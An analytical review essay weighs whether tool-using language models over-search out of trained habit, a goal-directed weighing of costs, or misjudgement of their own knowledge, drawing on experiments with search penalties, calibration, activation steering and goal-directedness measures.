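| *Search-R1* (reward for right answers) | 82.8% | 18.9% | 1.25 |
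| GRPO (reward for right answers) | 100% | 15.4% | 2.94 |

The model trained only by imitation searched on 52.5% of the questions it could have answered without searching. The two reward-trained models did so much more often. The share of redundant searches was similar for imitation and GRPO, so the two differed mainly in whether the model began to search at all. These results don't include how often the original model searched when given the same tool, so some of the 52.5% may predate the training.

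A habit of searching formed by imitation should be present before reinforcement learning begins, while one formed by reward should grow during it. Zeng and colleagues' figures for the 7-billion-parameter model suggest that both contribute. On the competition problems, the model made about 1.5 rounds of tool calls before the researchers trained it, 2.2 after imitation and 6.8 after reinforcement learning, so most of the growth came from reward. However, the developer had already trained the starting model to follow instructions, so the initial 1.5 rounds may also come from imitation or reward.

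Demonstrations are not necessary either. Song and colleagues obtained their best results from a base model, trained only to predict text, and gave it no examples of searching to copy. *ReSearch* (2025) also uses GRPO without any worked reasoning steps to imitate. A base model was still trained on a great deal of human writing, including descriptions of people looking things up, so these experiments rule out imitation of search records but not imitation of that writing.

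### Over-searching in general-purpose models

Most of the models in these training experiments are small and specialised, but Xie and colleagues studied general-purpose models, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Kimi-K2. They used three kinds of unanswerable question. Some ask about things nobody knows, such as the winner of the 2030 football World Cup. Some rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Others leave out necessary context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. They matched these questions with answerable ones of similar length and meaning, so that models could not tell the two groups apart by superficial features.

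Models with a search tool correctly refused less often on all three kinds of unanswerable question. The rate fell from 65.0% to 60.4% on questions with unknown answers, from 69.6% to 60.7% on those with false premises, and from 27.7% to 22.0% on those with missing context. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the drop. Its overall rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight fell by about 2.5 percentage points.

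In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to name two dragons that a cotton rat can eat. Without search, it replied that dragons are mythical and that cotton rats mostly eat plants. With search, it found pages about lizards called water dragons and named two kinds that might eat a cotton rat. The model could already give the right response, but it searched anyway and then answered a different question. This looks like a habit, although a model that expected the search to help would have done the same.

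On the questions they handled correctly, the models averaged 0.62 searches. Llama-3.3-70B searched most, averaging slightly under one search per question, and Mistral-Small-24B averaged only 0.24. Unlike the GRPO models that Tang and colleagues tested, these models must therefore have answered many questions without searching. If they search from habit, the habit is triggered by something more specific than being asked a question.

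The researchers also varied how many rounds of searching o4-mini could use. Average accuracy over answerable and unanswerable questions was 57.4% with no search, 59.9% with a limit of one and 60.9% with a limit of three. Between limits of three and 19, accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly while the cost per correct response nearly doubled, so the model evidently used some of the extra rounds even though they didn't improve accuracy. A model that imitates thorough research would behave this way, but so would one that treats extra searches as having no downside and keeps looking for small improvements.

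More reasoning had a weaker effect than the paper's summary suggests. When o4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6% and correct refusals fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. The cost per correct response almost tripled, but that includes the reasoning text as well as the searches. A deep research system (a model set up to run long investigations) had about 221 times the cost of GPT-4o-mini without search. Developers build such systems to be thorough, so this figure does not show whether the habit comes from reward, imitation or instructions.

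Another result fits poorly with a rigid habit. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages, the cost per correct response rose to about 3.6 times its previous level, which they attribute to additional searches. A model that searches again because it has not found what it needs is responding to the results, as a goal-directed searcher would. But the cost also includes the text the model reads, so part of the increase could come from longer pages.

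The other result came from adding to the prompt a warning that the question might be unanswerable and an instruction to answer "I don't know" if it was. Across six models, correct refusals rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. For GPT-4o-mini, the cost per correct response fell by more than half. The weights had not changed, so whatever leads these models to search is sensitive to what they are told about the task. Habit could still explain this, because training on refusals might have taught the models to treat such a warning as a cue to answer without searching.

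Search results also contribute to the problem. For unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that the question had no good answer. When a model retrieved only such documents, it correctly declined about 90% of the time or more, compared with less than 20% when it retrieved none. Web pages mostly record what people know, so a model that searches for evidence that nobody knows something will usually find little. Adding artificial documents indicating that a question had no good answer raised correct refusals by only 3.6 percentage points.

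### Whether a model copies its own earlier searches

Xie and colleagues also report that over-searching gets worse as a conversation goes on. They gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns and kept the final question the same. The earlier questions were all answerable, all unanswerable, or a mix. After answerable questions, the model became less likely to decline a final question that had no answer. After unanswerable ones, its refusals held steady or improved slightly. The cost per correct response rose with conversation length in all three cases.

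A language model continues the text in front of it, so it could copy its own earlier behaviour. If a conversation contains eight questions, each followed by a search, a ninth search continues the pattern. This imitation would happen while the model is in use, without changing its weights. It would also make a weak tendency to search look strong by the end of a long conversation.

The evidence that the model copies earlier answers is better than the evidence that it copies earlier searches. The final question was the same after each kind of history, so the difference in refusals must come from the history. But the paper does not report how many searches the model made at each turn. Its evidence for more searching is the rising cost, which includes input tokens at a quarter of the price of output tokens. A longer conversation means more input, so the cost could rise even if the model searched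 no more at the ninth turn than at the first.

The change in refusals also has a goal-directed explanation. Eight sensible questions are some evidence that the ninth has an answer, and a history of unanswerable questions is evidence that it doesn't. A better test would remove the earlier searches from the record but keep the questions and answers. If the model then searches less on the final question, it had been copying its searches. If nothing changes, it is more likely to have been responding to that evidence. Whatever the result, copying earlier turns cannot explain the first search in a conversation.

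### Whether reward can teach a model to weigh costs

Defenders of the goal-directed view can accept everything above about GRPO and reply that reward shapes goals and calculations as well as habits. If training penalises each search, a model that estimates the benefit of searching will outscore one that always searches and one that never does. On a wide enough range of questions, training should therefore favour models that make this estimate. Needless searches would then result from a reward that didn't penalise searching, and wouldn't show that the model is unable to take such a penalty into account.

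The reward that Zeng and colleagues used to cut tool calls supports this reply. They took models already trained with reinforcement learning and deducted 0.05 for each tool call in a correct solution. A right answer started at +1 and a wrong one at −1, so a right answer with 16 calls still earned 0.2, more than any wrong answer. Average calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy changed by about one percentage point, down in the smaller model and up in the larger. However, the smaller model lost about four points on the 2024 competition problems.

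These averages combine easy and hard problems. The breakdown below, in rounds of tool calls per problem, is more informative.

| Model and training | Grade-school problems | 2024 competition | 2025 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 7B, reward for right answers | 2.2 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| 7B, with a charge per call | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 32B, before training | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
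| 32B, reward for right answers | 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 32B, with a charge per call | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Before training, the smaller model called the tool about as often on grade-school arithmetic as on competition problems, which looks more like habit than any of the later behavior does. Rewarding right answers made both models' tool use depend on how hard the problem was, and it halved the larger model's calls on easy problems. This is some evidence against the claim that such a reward only builds a habit of calling tools. Adding a penalty for tool calls then removed most of the remaining calls on easy problems but left more of the calls on hard ones.

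Hard problems also contain more steps, and each step can trigger a tool call, so a difference in the number of calls between easy and hard problems does not prove that the model weighs whether a call is worth making. Zeng and colleagues also warn that results with a Python interpreter may not apply to search engines.

Tang and colleagues had less success with a fixed penalty on search calls. Accuracy fell below that of the model rewarded only for right answers, and training collapsed at around step 250 as the model stopped making searches it needed. The last row of the earlier table suggests one way this can happen. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, then on a question the model never gets right, searching receives −1 and not searching receives +1. Training then discourages searches on the hardest questions, where the model may need them most.

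They replaced the fixed penalty with one that depends on the question. During training, the model made eight attempts at each question, four with search and four without. If at least two of the attempts without search were right, the researchers treated the question as needing no search and deducted 0.05 for each search. If all the attempts without search failed and at least one with search succeeded, they deducted points only for searches beyond the fewest that had produced a right answer. Otherwise they deducted nothing. The deductions applied only to fully correct answers, and only after the model had learned to use the search tool.

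Compared with GRPO rewarded only for right answers, average searches per question fell by 43% to 67% in the three models tested, and average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points. When the researchers dropped the staging and applied the deductions to the smallest model from the start, its average accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%. It also mattered that they kept re-estimating which questions the model could answer unaided, because the share of such questions rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

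Even after this training, the three models searched on between 45.9% and 60.6% of the questions they could answer without searching. A defender of the habit view can also explain the improvement. The reward measures the benefit of searching by comparing completed attempts, but the model has to decide whether to search from the question alone. It might have learned to estimate its own chance of being right, or only that some kinds of question usually get a higher reward without a search. Huang and colleagues list predicting the benefit of a search in advance as an open problem. A model that had learned only which kinds of question to search on would make mistakes when a question differs from others of its kind, for example by answering directly when a simple question about a famous person asks for an obscure fact.

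## The case that models search because they misjudge what they know

A model can also search too much while sensibly trying to answer correctly, because it may misjudge what it knows or what a search will add. Developers would then have to improve those estimates but could leave its goal unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues propose that models make both mistakes when they apply the rule that a tool call is worth making if $V(p_1 - p_0) > c$. The models estimate $p_0$, their chance of being right from memory, far too low, and $p_1$, their chance of being right with a tool, too high, at close to 1.

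If calls carry no penalty and the tool helps even slightly, these mistakes make no difference, because the model should call anyway. Misjudgement helps explain the calls only when they carry a penalty that matters to the model or make its answers worse. Tools do sometimes make answers worse. On grade-school problems that each model could usually solve alone, access to a Python interpreter lowered Gemini 3's accuracy from 98.0% to 86.5% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 99.3% to 94.2%. A model that chose tools to maximize accuracy and could predict these effects would not use the interpreter on these problems. However, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell four points even though it made only one call per ten problems, so some of the harm may come from the tool instructions in the prompt.

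### Calls on problems the model can already solve

Zeng and colleagues measured what a model knows by having it answer each problem 1,024 times without tools and recording how often it was right. With that many answers, the standard error is about one percentage point for a problem the model gets right 90% of the time, compared with 11 points for eight answers. They sorted the problems into 11 groups by this score, then gave the model the interpreter and counted how many times the model called it over eight attempts per problem.

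In this test, the number of calls stayed roughly level as unaided accuracy rose. Where unaided accuracy was below 20%, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls. Qwen3-8B's average of 2.2 calls on problems it could usually solve alone is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports 0.56 calls for this model on easy grade-school problems.

False beliefs could explain the level rate of calls. If a model gave itself a 60% chance on every problem, it would underrate itself on the easy ones and overrate itself on the hard ones, and it would be equally inclined to call on both. The missing calls on the hardest problems are harder to explain, because the model would have to be more confident about problems it nearly always gets wrong than about problems it nearly always gets right. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model wrongly believes it has already solved the hardest problems, but they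 did not measure its confidence when it decided whether to call.

The 1,024 answers to each problem disagreed less as accuracy rose. The spread of a model's answers therefore indicates which problems it can solve, but its calls did not follow this spread. Either the model's estimate of its own knowledge doesn't account for the spread, or the decision to call doesn't depend on such an estimate. The evidence on hard problems is also limited, because the test combined 1,319 grade-school problems with only 60 competition problems.

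Another test offered models only tools that were irrelevant to the request. Leading models correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases on average, and open-source models in 62.5%. Misjudgement explains the remaining cases, where models did call a tool, only if the model expected an irrelevant tool to help. A habit of calling any available tool is a simpler explanation, though a model might also misread a tool's description.

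### Training that was meant to correct the belief

Zeng and colleagues reasoned that if models underrate their knowledge, correcting this should reduce their calls to the interpreter. They collected correct solutions to grade-school problems and paired solutions that used at most one call with solutions to the same problem that used many. They trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights to make the solution with fewer calls more likely relative to the other. Calls fell by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use the interpreter, but by only 22.7% in Qwen3-8B.

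| Model | Problems | Calls before | Calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool-32B | Grade-school | 2.5 | 0.5 | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| ReTool-32B | 2024 competition | 3.1 | 1.2 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| ReTool-32B | 2025 competition | 3.1 | 2.5 | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Grade-school | 2.2 | 1.6 | 86.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2024 competition | 1.9 | 1.4 | 43.3% | 33.3% |
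| Qwen3-8B | 2025 competition | 1.2 | 1.5 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The researchers conclude that they brought the models' perceived knowledge closer to their actual knowledge. But each training pair only identified the preferred solution, which had fewer calls. A model could learn from this to trust its memory, or only to make fewer calls when a problem looks like grade-school arithmetic. ReTool-32B's calls dropped most on the kind of problem used in training, which fits both explanations. To show that the training changed a belief, the researchers would have had to measure the model's confidence before and after training.

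### Searches that a model could have skipped

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split search models' work on multi-step questions into steps. Wherever a model had searched, they asked it to answer the same sub-question from memory, with the earlier text still in its context. *Search-R1*'s model could have answered correctly without searching in 27.7% of its search steps, and *R1-Searcher*'s in 20.2%. In the steps where they didn't search, *Search-R1*'s model was wrong 34% of the time and *R1-Searcher*'s 63%.

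Errors in both directions suggest poor judgement, but the 27.7% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with a 27.7% chance of answering each sub-question correctly from memory would get about 27.7% of them right, yet searching on every one would still be sensible. Estimating how likely the model was to be right takes repeated attempts from memory, like those of Zeng and colleagues, because a single attempt shows only whether it happened to be right.

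The same researchers also tested whether certainty was linked to accuracy. Four smaller models from the *Search-R1* family each answered every question five times, and the researchers separated the answers by the lowest probability the model had assigned to any token in its search queries. Across four datasets, the more certain answers were more accurate in ten of 16 comparisons and tied in the other six. The researchers take this as evidence that models do better when they are more certain of what they need to look up. However, a model can be certain how to word a query without having assessed whether it needs to search. A confusing question could also lower both certainty and accuracy.

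They turned this measure into a training method called β-GRPO, which rewards a correct answer that involved searching only if the lowest probability exceeds a threshold of 0.4. Average accuracy was 34.4%, compared with 30.9% for a model trained without the threshold. The share of avoidable searches was similar (19.9% against 21.1%), but the error rate in steps without a search was 34.7%, compared with 42.0%. The method therefore did little to reduce over-searching, and most of its benefit came from the steps where the model did not search.

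Models' stated confidence also fits poorly with the idea that they underrate their knowledge. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B how confident it was in its answers. On one set of factual questions, it was right only 15.5% of the time without tools, yet its average confidence in wrong answers was 88%. After reinforcement learning with a search tool, its accuracy rose to 43.1% and its confidence in wrong answers rose to 95%. The researchers compared confidence on the same questions, which the model got wrong in every condition. With a code interpreter, its confidence in wrong mathematics answers fell.

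This is some evidence that models trust search too much. But being confident in an answer after reading the results is different from expecting, before searching, that the results will help.

### Comparing a model's choice with the alternatives

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026) cites a proposal that an agent should start using tools where its own knowledge runs out. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, point out that this isn't enough, because a tool may not help even when the model doesn't know the answer. They therefore ran each model on the same tasks with no tool, with a tool it had to use, and with a tool it could choose whether to use.

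The researchers define true need as a score below an acceptable level when the model works without the tool, and true utility as the score with the tool minus the score without it. To measure perceived need, they asked the model whether it knew the answer or needed help. They inferred perceived utility from the model's behaviour, treating a tool call as evidence that the model believed the tool would be useful.

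In the main task, models described 500 names taken from real chatbot conversations, and another model scored each description by the share of its claims that were correct. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the names, and searching improved its answers on 154 of these. It already did well on the other 150 names, and searching made 48 of those answers worse. For example, without searching, it accurately described "Sky Blue" as a colour. After searching, it wrote about football clubs, and its score fell from 1 to 0.58.

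The table gives the scores, with the share of names searched in brackets. The "same share at random" column, calculated from the other figures, gives the expected score if the model searched equally often but picked the names at random.

| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's choice | Same share at random | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
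| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 when it chose whether to search, against 0.94 when the better option was picked for each question in hindsight. That gap overstates how badly the model misjudged, because picking the better of two answers afterwards also benefits from luck. Suppose every answer scores 0.7 or 1.0 with equal probability, whether or not the model searches. Always searching and never searching would both average 0.85, but taking the better answer each time would average 0.925.

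The comparison with random choice is fairer. GPT-OSS-120B searched on only 30% of the names but gained 0.11 of the 0.15 it would have gained by always searching, so it must have searched mostly where searching helped. In a second task of real user queries, always searching lowered its score from 0.53 to 0.45. When it chose when to search, it scored 0.57, compared with about 0.50 for the same number of random searches. These results are evidence against the model searching by reflex on every question, but it could still search by reflex when a name looks obscure, such as the product code CDA01, which was in the test.

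The behaviour of Llama and Mistral is harder to explain as a misjudgment of what they know. On the 500 names, Llama searched every time and Mistral never did, although searching would have raised Mistral's score by 0.13. (A separate comparison in the paper lists 340 searches for Llama and 172 for Mistral on the same names, without explaining the discrepancy.) Mistral searched on about 80% of questions in a third task, which used short factual questions such as where Usher was born. Its accuracy without search was low there, so it may have recognised that it needed help. But the prompts about names used the phrase "what you know", which Mistral may have treated as a cue to answer from memory.

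### Whether a call expresses a belief

The definition of perceived utility creates a problem for the misjudgement view. If every call counts as a belief that the tool will help, every useless call counts as a false belief, whatever caused it. A model that calls the tool out of habit, without estimating whether it will help, would get the same diagnosis as a model that estimates badly.

When Wu, Lee and colleagues asked Llama to square 1,000 large numbers, it got every answer wrong with or without a calculator, yet it called the calculator every time. By their definition, Llama had 1,000 false beliefs about the calculator. But it could equally have been calling the calculator out of habit whenever it saw a multiplication.

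Asking a model whether it needs help avoids this problem because the answer doesn't rely on its search calls. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help, as a model acting on its beliefs would. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting no need. It might have done so from habit, or to check an answer it thought it knew. The reports also aren't a firm measure of belief, because they changed noticeably when the researchers reworded the question.

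Wu, Lee and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations. For most models, the classifiers predicted true need better than the models' own reports did. They were much less reliable at predicting utility, which depends on what the tool will return. A model might therefore have usable information about what it knows but little about whether a search will help.

Some errors may also arise after the model has judged correctly, and false beliefs about what it knows cannot account for these. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, and finds a gap between what models recognise internally and what they do. The title of *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) makes a similar claim, and *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* describes agents that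 keep searching after correctly judging results to be useless.

### Searching on a limited budget

Wu, Lee and colleagues also gave the models a budget of 10,000 dollars for 500 questions and varied the price of a call. At 25 dollars a call, for example, a model could afford 400 calls. One version of the prompt stated how many calls remained. The other gave only the price, the total budget and the number of calls so far, so the model had to work out the remainder.

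When the prompt stated the remaining budget, most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the budget, while Llama and Mistral responded only weakly to the price. Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even when calls cost more than 50 dollars. When the models had to work out the remaining budget themselves, none of them controlled their spending.

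The models also chose poorly which questions to search on. The researchers compared each model's calls with the list of questions on which searching helped most, and found little overlap except sometimes under the tightest budgets. A model that misjudges what it knows could behave this way, searching less as the price rises but still choosing the wrong questions. However, the method exaggerates the problem because the researchers counted only the earliest calls that fit the budget, so a model that exceeded the budget got no credit for better choices later in the list.

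The contrast between the two prompts fits a habit better, since the models responded to an explicit count of remaining calls but not to the same limit in a less familiar form. But the second prompt required some arithmetic and planning, so a model with the goal of saving money might still have failed. The researchers also let calls continue after the money ran out, so overspending had no penalty.

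### Separating a false belief from a reflex

To separate the two explanations, researchers need a measure of a model's belief that doesn't depend on whether the model searches. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) developed one for a related decision, whether to answer a question or decline. They first gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to decline, and measured confidence from the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. Then they repeated the questions with the option to decline.

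Models were more likely to decline to answer in the second round when their confidence had been low in the first. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the other factors tested, which included features of the wording. The researchers then changed the confidence of one model, Gemma 3 27B, directly. They took the average difference between its internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted that difference while the model was deciding whether to answer. The model declined less often when they raised its confidence and more often when they lowered it.

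Researchers could use the same design but give the model the option to search instead of the option to decline. If models search because they underrate their knowledge, raising their confidence should reduce searching and lowering it should increase searching. If searching is a reflex that doesn't depend on what models believe they know, neither change should affect it. Kumaran and colleagues chose their high- and low-confidence questions partly by how strongly the model leaned towards declining, so the activations may also reflect that leaning. To avoid a similar problem with search, researchers should take the activations from a session with no search tool.

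A simpler test would correct the model's belief about how much it knows. Suppose a model can answer 95% of questions about European capitals correctly without searching, but searches on most of them even when each search has a price. The prompt could list its results on similar questions one by one, so that the model has to work out its success rate itself. If it had underrated its knowledge and takes the record into account, it should search less on capitals. As a control, another prompt could give an equally good record on an unrelated subject.

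Neither test would rule out a habit of searching whenever confidence is low. Raising the confidence of a model with this habit would reduce its searching, even if the model never considered what a search could add. Researchers would also have to vary how useful the tool is. For example, they could tell an unsure model that the search engine covers only cooking recipes, then ask it about treaties. The model should stop searching if it weighs the benefit of a search, but carry on if it searches whenever its confidence is low.

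## The case against choosing between habit and goal

If a model searches whenever its confidence is low, its decision depends on its existing knowledge but not on what a search could add, so neither "habitual" nor "goal-directed" describes it well. Asking for a single label may be a mistake, because a model might search partly from habit and partly to serve a goal, or be goal-directed only to some degree. Habit and planning might even be two descriptions of the same computation.

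### Two systems in one agent

After long training, rats tend to go on pressing a lever for a food they no longer want, yet they may visit the food tray less often. (The evidence about the tray is thinner.) Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this with two systems that both estimate how likely an action is to lead to reward. For any action $a$ in a situation $s$ that does not end the task, the value is

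$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$. The chain stops at an outcome, such as eating a pellet, whose value is the chance that it is rewarding.

Each time, the planning system works through the fact that pressing brings a pellet to the tray and that going to the tray means eating it. The other system stores a single number for each action, learned from experience. That number doesn't record which food the action produces, so when the food becomes disgusting, the number stays the same until the animal presses again and gets the food.

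Each system also tracks how uncertain its estimate is, and the more certain system sets the value. Early in training, that system is planning, because it makes better use of limited experience. But every step of planning adds some error, so after long training the stored value becomes more reliable for pressing the lever, which is two steps from eating. Planning remains more reliable for going to the tray, which is only one step from eating. It also remains more reliable for pressing when there are two actions and two foods to learn about, because the animal has less experience of each.

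In a search model, the decision to start searching is far from the reward and the final answer is close to it. If a similar competition occurred there, long training would turn the first search into a reflex but leave later decisions to planning. The models that Tang and colleagues trained fit this pattern, since they searched on every question but varied the number of searches. Such a model might look up every treaty by reflex, yet word its query carefully and stop once two pages agree. A higher price per search would then reduce its later searches but not its first. If the prompt said that the search engine covered only French newspapers, the model would write its query in French, but it would still search when no French newspaper could answer the question.

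Daw and colleagues also describe a finer mixture, in which an agent plans a few steps ahead and uses stored values for the rest. A model might predict that a search will return pages, and treat having pages as good without working out whether they could change its answer. Such a model would stop searching if the search engine went down but keep searching if the engine returned useless pages, and its written reasoning could still look like a plan.

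In rats, damage to one brain region can remove one kind of control and leave the other. A language model is a single network, so mixed behaviour in it need not come from separate parts. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built with a habit controller, a goal-directed controller and an arbiter. Because that mixture was designed, it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

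An experiment by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, is more informative about trained models. They interrupted agents partway through household tasks in a text simulation, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and allowed the agents to ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol carried on almost automatically where the context suggested a next step, such as when the agent was holding an object beside a shelf, and acted without asking in 99.7% of its responses. Where it still had to choose an object or a destination, it usually asked, and acted without asking in only 28.9%. However, an agent's earlier actions are evidence about the missing task, so putting the object on the shelf may have been a sensible guess.

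### Goal-directedness by degrees

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, treat goal-directedness as a quantity: how far a model uses the capabilities it has towards the goal it was given. They define it as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c^*}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

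where $R_\pi$ is the model's score on the task, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ is the score of an agent with the same capabilities that used them fully. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 0.75. A weak model can still score 1 if it does its best.

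In the information-gathering task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower by choosing two blocks from a set of three, four or five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of four by about half a centimetre. The researchers tested how well each model could measure in a separate task, where it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would have built with estimates that good.

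They tested eight models in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, though both appeared to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 10.17 cm and 10.29 cm for two of them, a difference far too small to trust. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor arrangement without doing so.

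This is the opposite of over-searching. The measurements were free and unlimited, so a model whose only goal was the tower should have taken more of them, as should a model with a general urge to gather information. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would give them a reason to measure less. The models tested are now old, and the results leave out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

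Later studies also find that models gather too little information, or the wrong kind. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models did consistently worse than simple strategies that explored first and then used the best option found. When one small model searched for the highest point on a curve, it often settled on a local peak and spent most of its remaining queries nearby. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to learn which of two partners was better, but they usually committed to one within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes poor exploration mainly to incentives, because developers usually optimise agents to finish a task in few steps.

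In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) had models search for the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants using 60 noisy measurements. The models could use each measurement to test a new variant or repeat an earlier test, and they made errors in both directions. The table compares them with a scripted rule that repeats its best variant a fixed number of times per round. The best possible final pick on the generated data has a value of 8.76.

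| | Repeated tests, generated data | Repeated tests, data from a real protein | Value of final pick, generated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 63.3% | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 91.9% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 96.0% | 7.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 19.4% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 11.1% | 7.69 |
| Scripted rule | 23.8% | 0.9% | 7.87 |

The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the researchers chose its number of repeats after seeing which worked best. The three models that repeated most still repeated at least half of their tests when every reading was exact and a repeat could reveal nothing. They may have run out of new variants to propose rather than repeated tests from habit, since giving them a list of untried variants reduced the repeats, while a summary of their past readings made little difference. Because the number of measurements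 was fixed, the experiment shows which information the models chose, but not how much they would have gathered if they could decide.

Together, these results make it unlikely that models have a general tendency to gather information. A model that overuses a search engine probably does so for a more specific reason, such as how developers trained it to use that tool.

A score for goal-directedness doesn't show whether a model searches from habit or to serve a goal, because a model with a habit of measuring every block ten times would do very well on the tower task. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with counting measurements, since a model can get stuck repeating the same output. It would be more useful to measure how much a behaviour declines when it stops being useful. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal,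 Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B find its way through small mazes. The model picked up the key in every run when a locked door blocked the route, and in 17% of runs when there was no door. Its behaviour therefore depended mostly, but not entirely, on whether the key was useful. Researchers could measure search in the same way.

### Whose goal the test assumes

All these measures require the researcher to name a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a score shows only how well the researcher's formal model fits the system. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same run, and a researcher could add conditions to any of them without changing the prediction.

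The same problem arises with search, because a defender of the goal-directed view could explain almost any search by choosing a suitable goal afterwards. Looking up the location of Cornell University may be wasteful if the model's goal is a correct answer, but it is necessary if the goal is an answer with a source.

Researchers who study human habits have also faced this problem. In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) argue that a test for habit is valid only if it is sensitive enough and changes the outcomes that might control the behaviour. They ran three experiments modelled on earlier studies that had found apparent habits, but changed different outcomes. Participants knew about outcomes that could have controlled their behaviour.

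Researchers can limit the problem by listing the plausible goals before the experiment and choosing changes that should affect searching differently depending on the goal. For example, a model that searches in order to cite sources should search less when the prompt explains that the user will see only a one-word answer, while a model that searches to be right should search just as much. This won't identify the model's one true goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard may be right that there isn't one. But if the list is fixed in advance, its predictions can fail, and each failure makes it harder to explain the searching by a goal.

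### Planning stored in a policy

Someone who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 gives the same answer as someone who adds up seven eights. Similarly, a model could store the conclusions of planning in its policy, meaning the way it chooses actions. Suppose training penalizes each search by 0.05, and searching raises the expected score by 0.30 on questions about obscure treaties and by 0.01 on questions about capital cities. A model that works out whether each search is worth the penalty will look up the treaties and answer the capitals from memory, and so will a model that has learned only the rule "search for treaties, not for capitals".

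The second model's rule is correct because of the values the first model calculates. So the second model searches for treaties both because training rewarded doing so and because searching for treaties is worthwhile. Daw and colleagues take a similar view of the brain. Both of the systems they describe serve the same ends, and the stored values approximate the planned ones with less computation. If habit and planning lead to the same choices for the same reason, it may seem pointless to ask which one a model is using.

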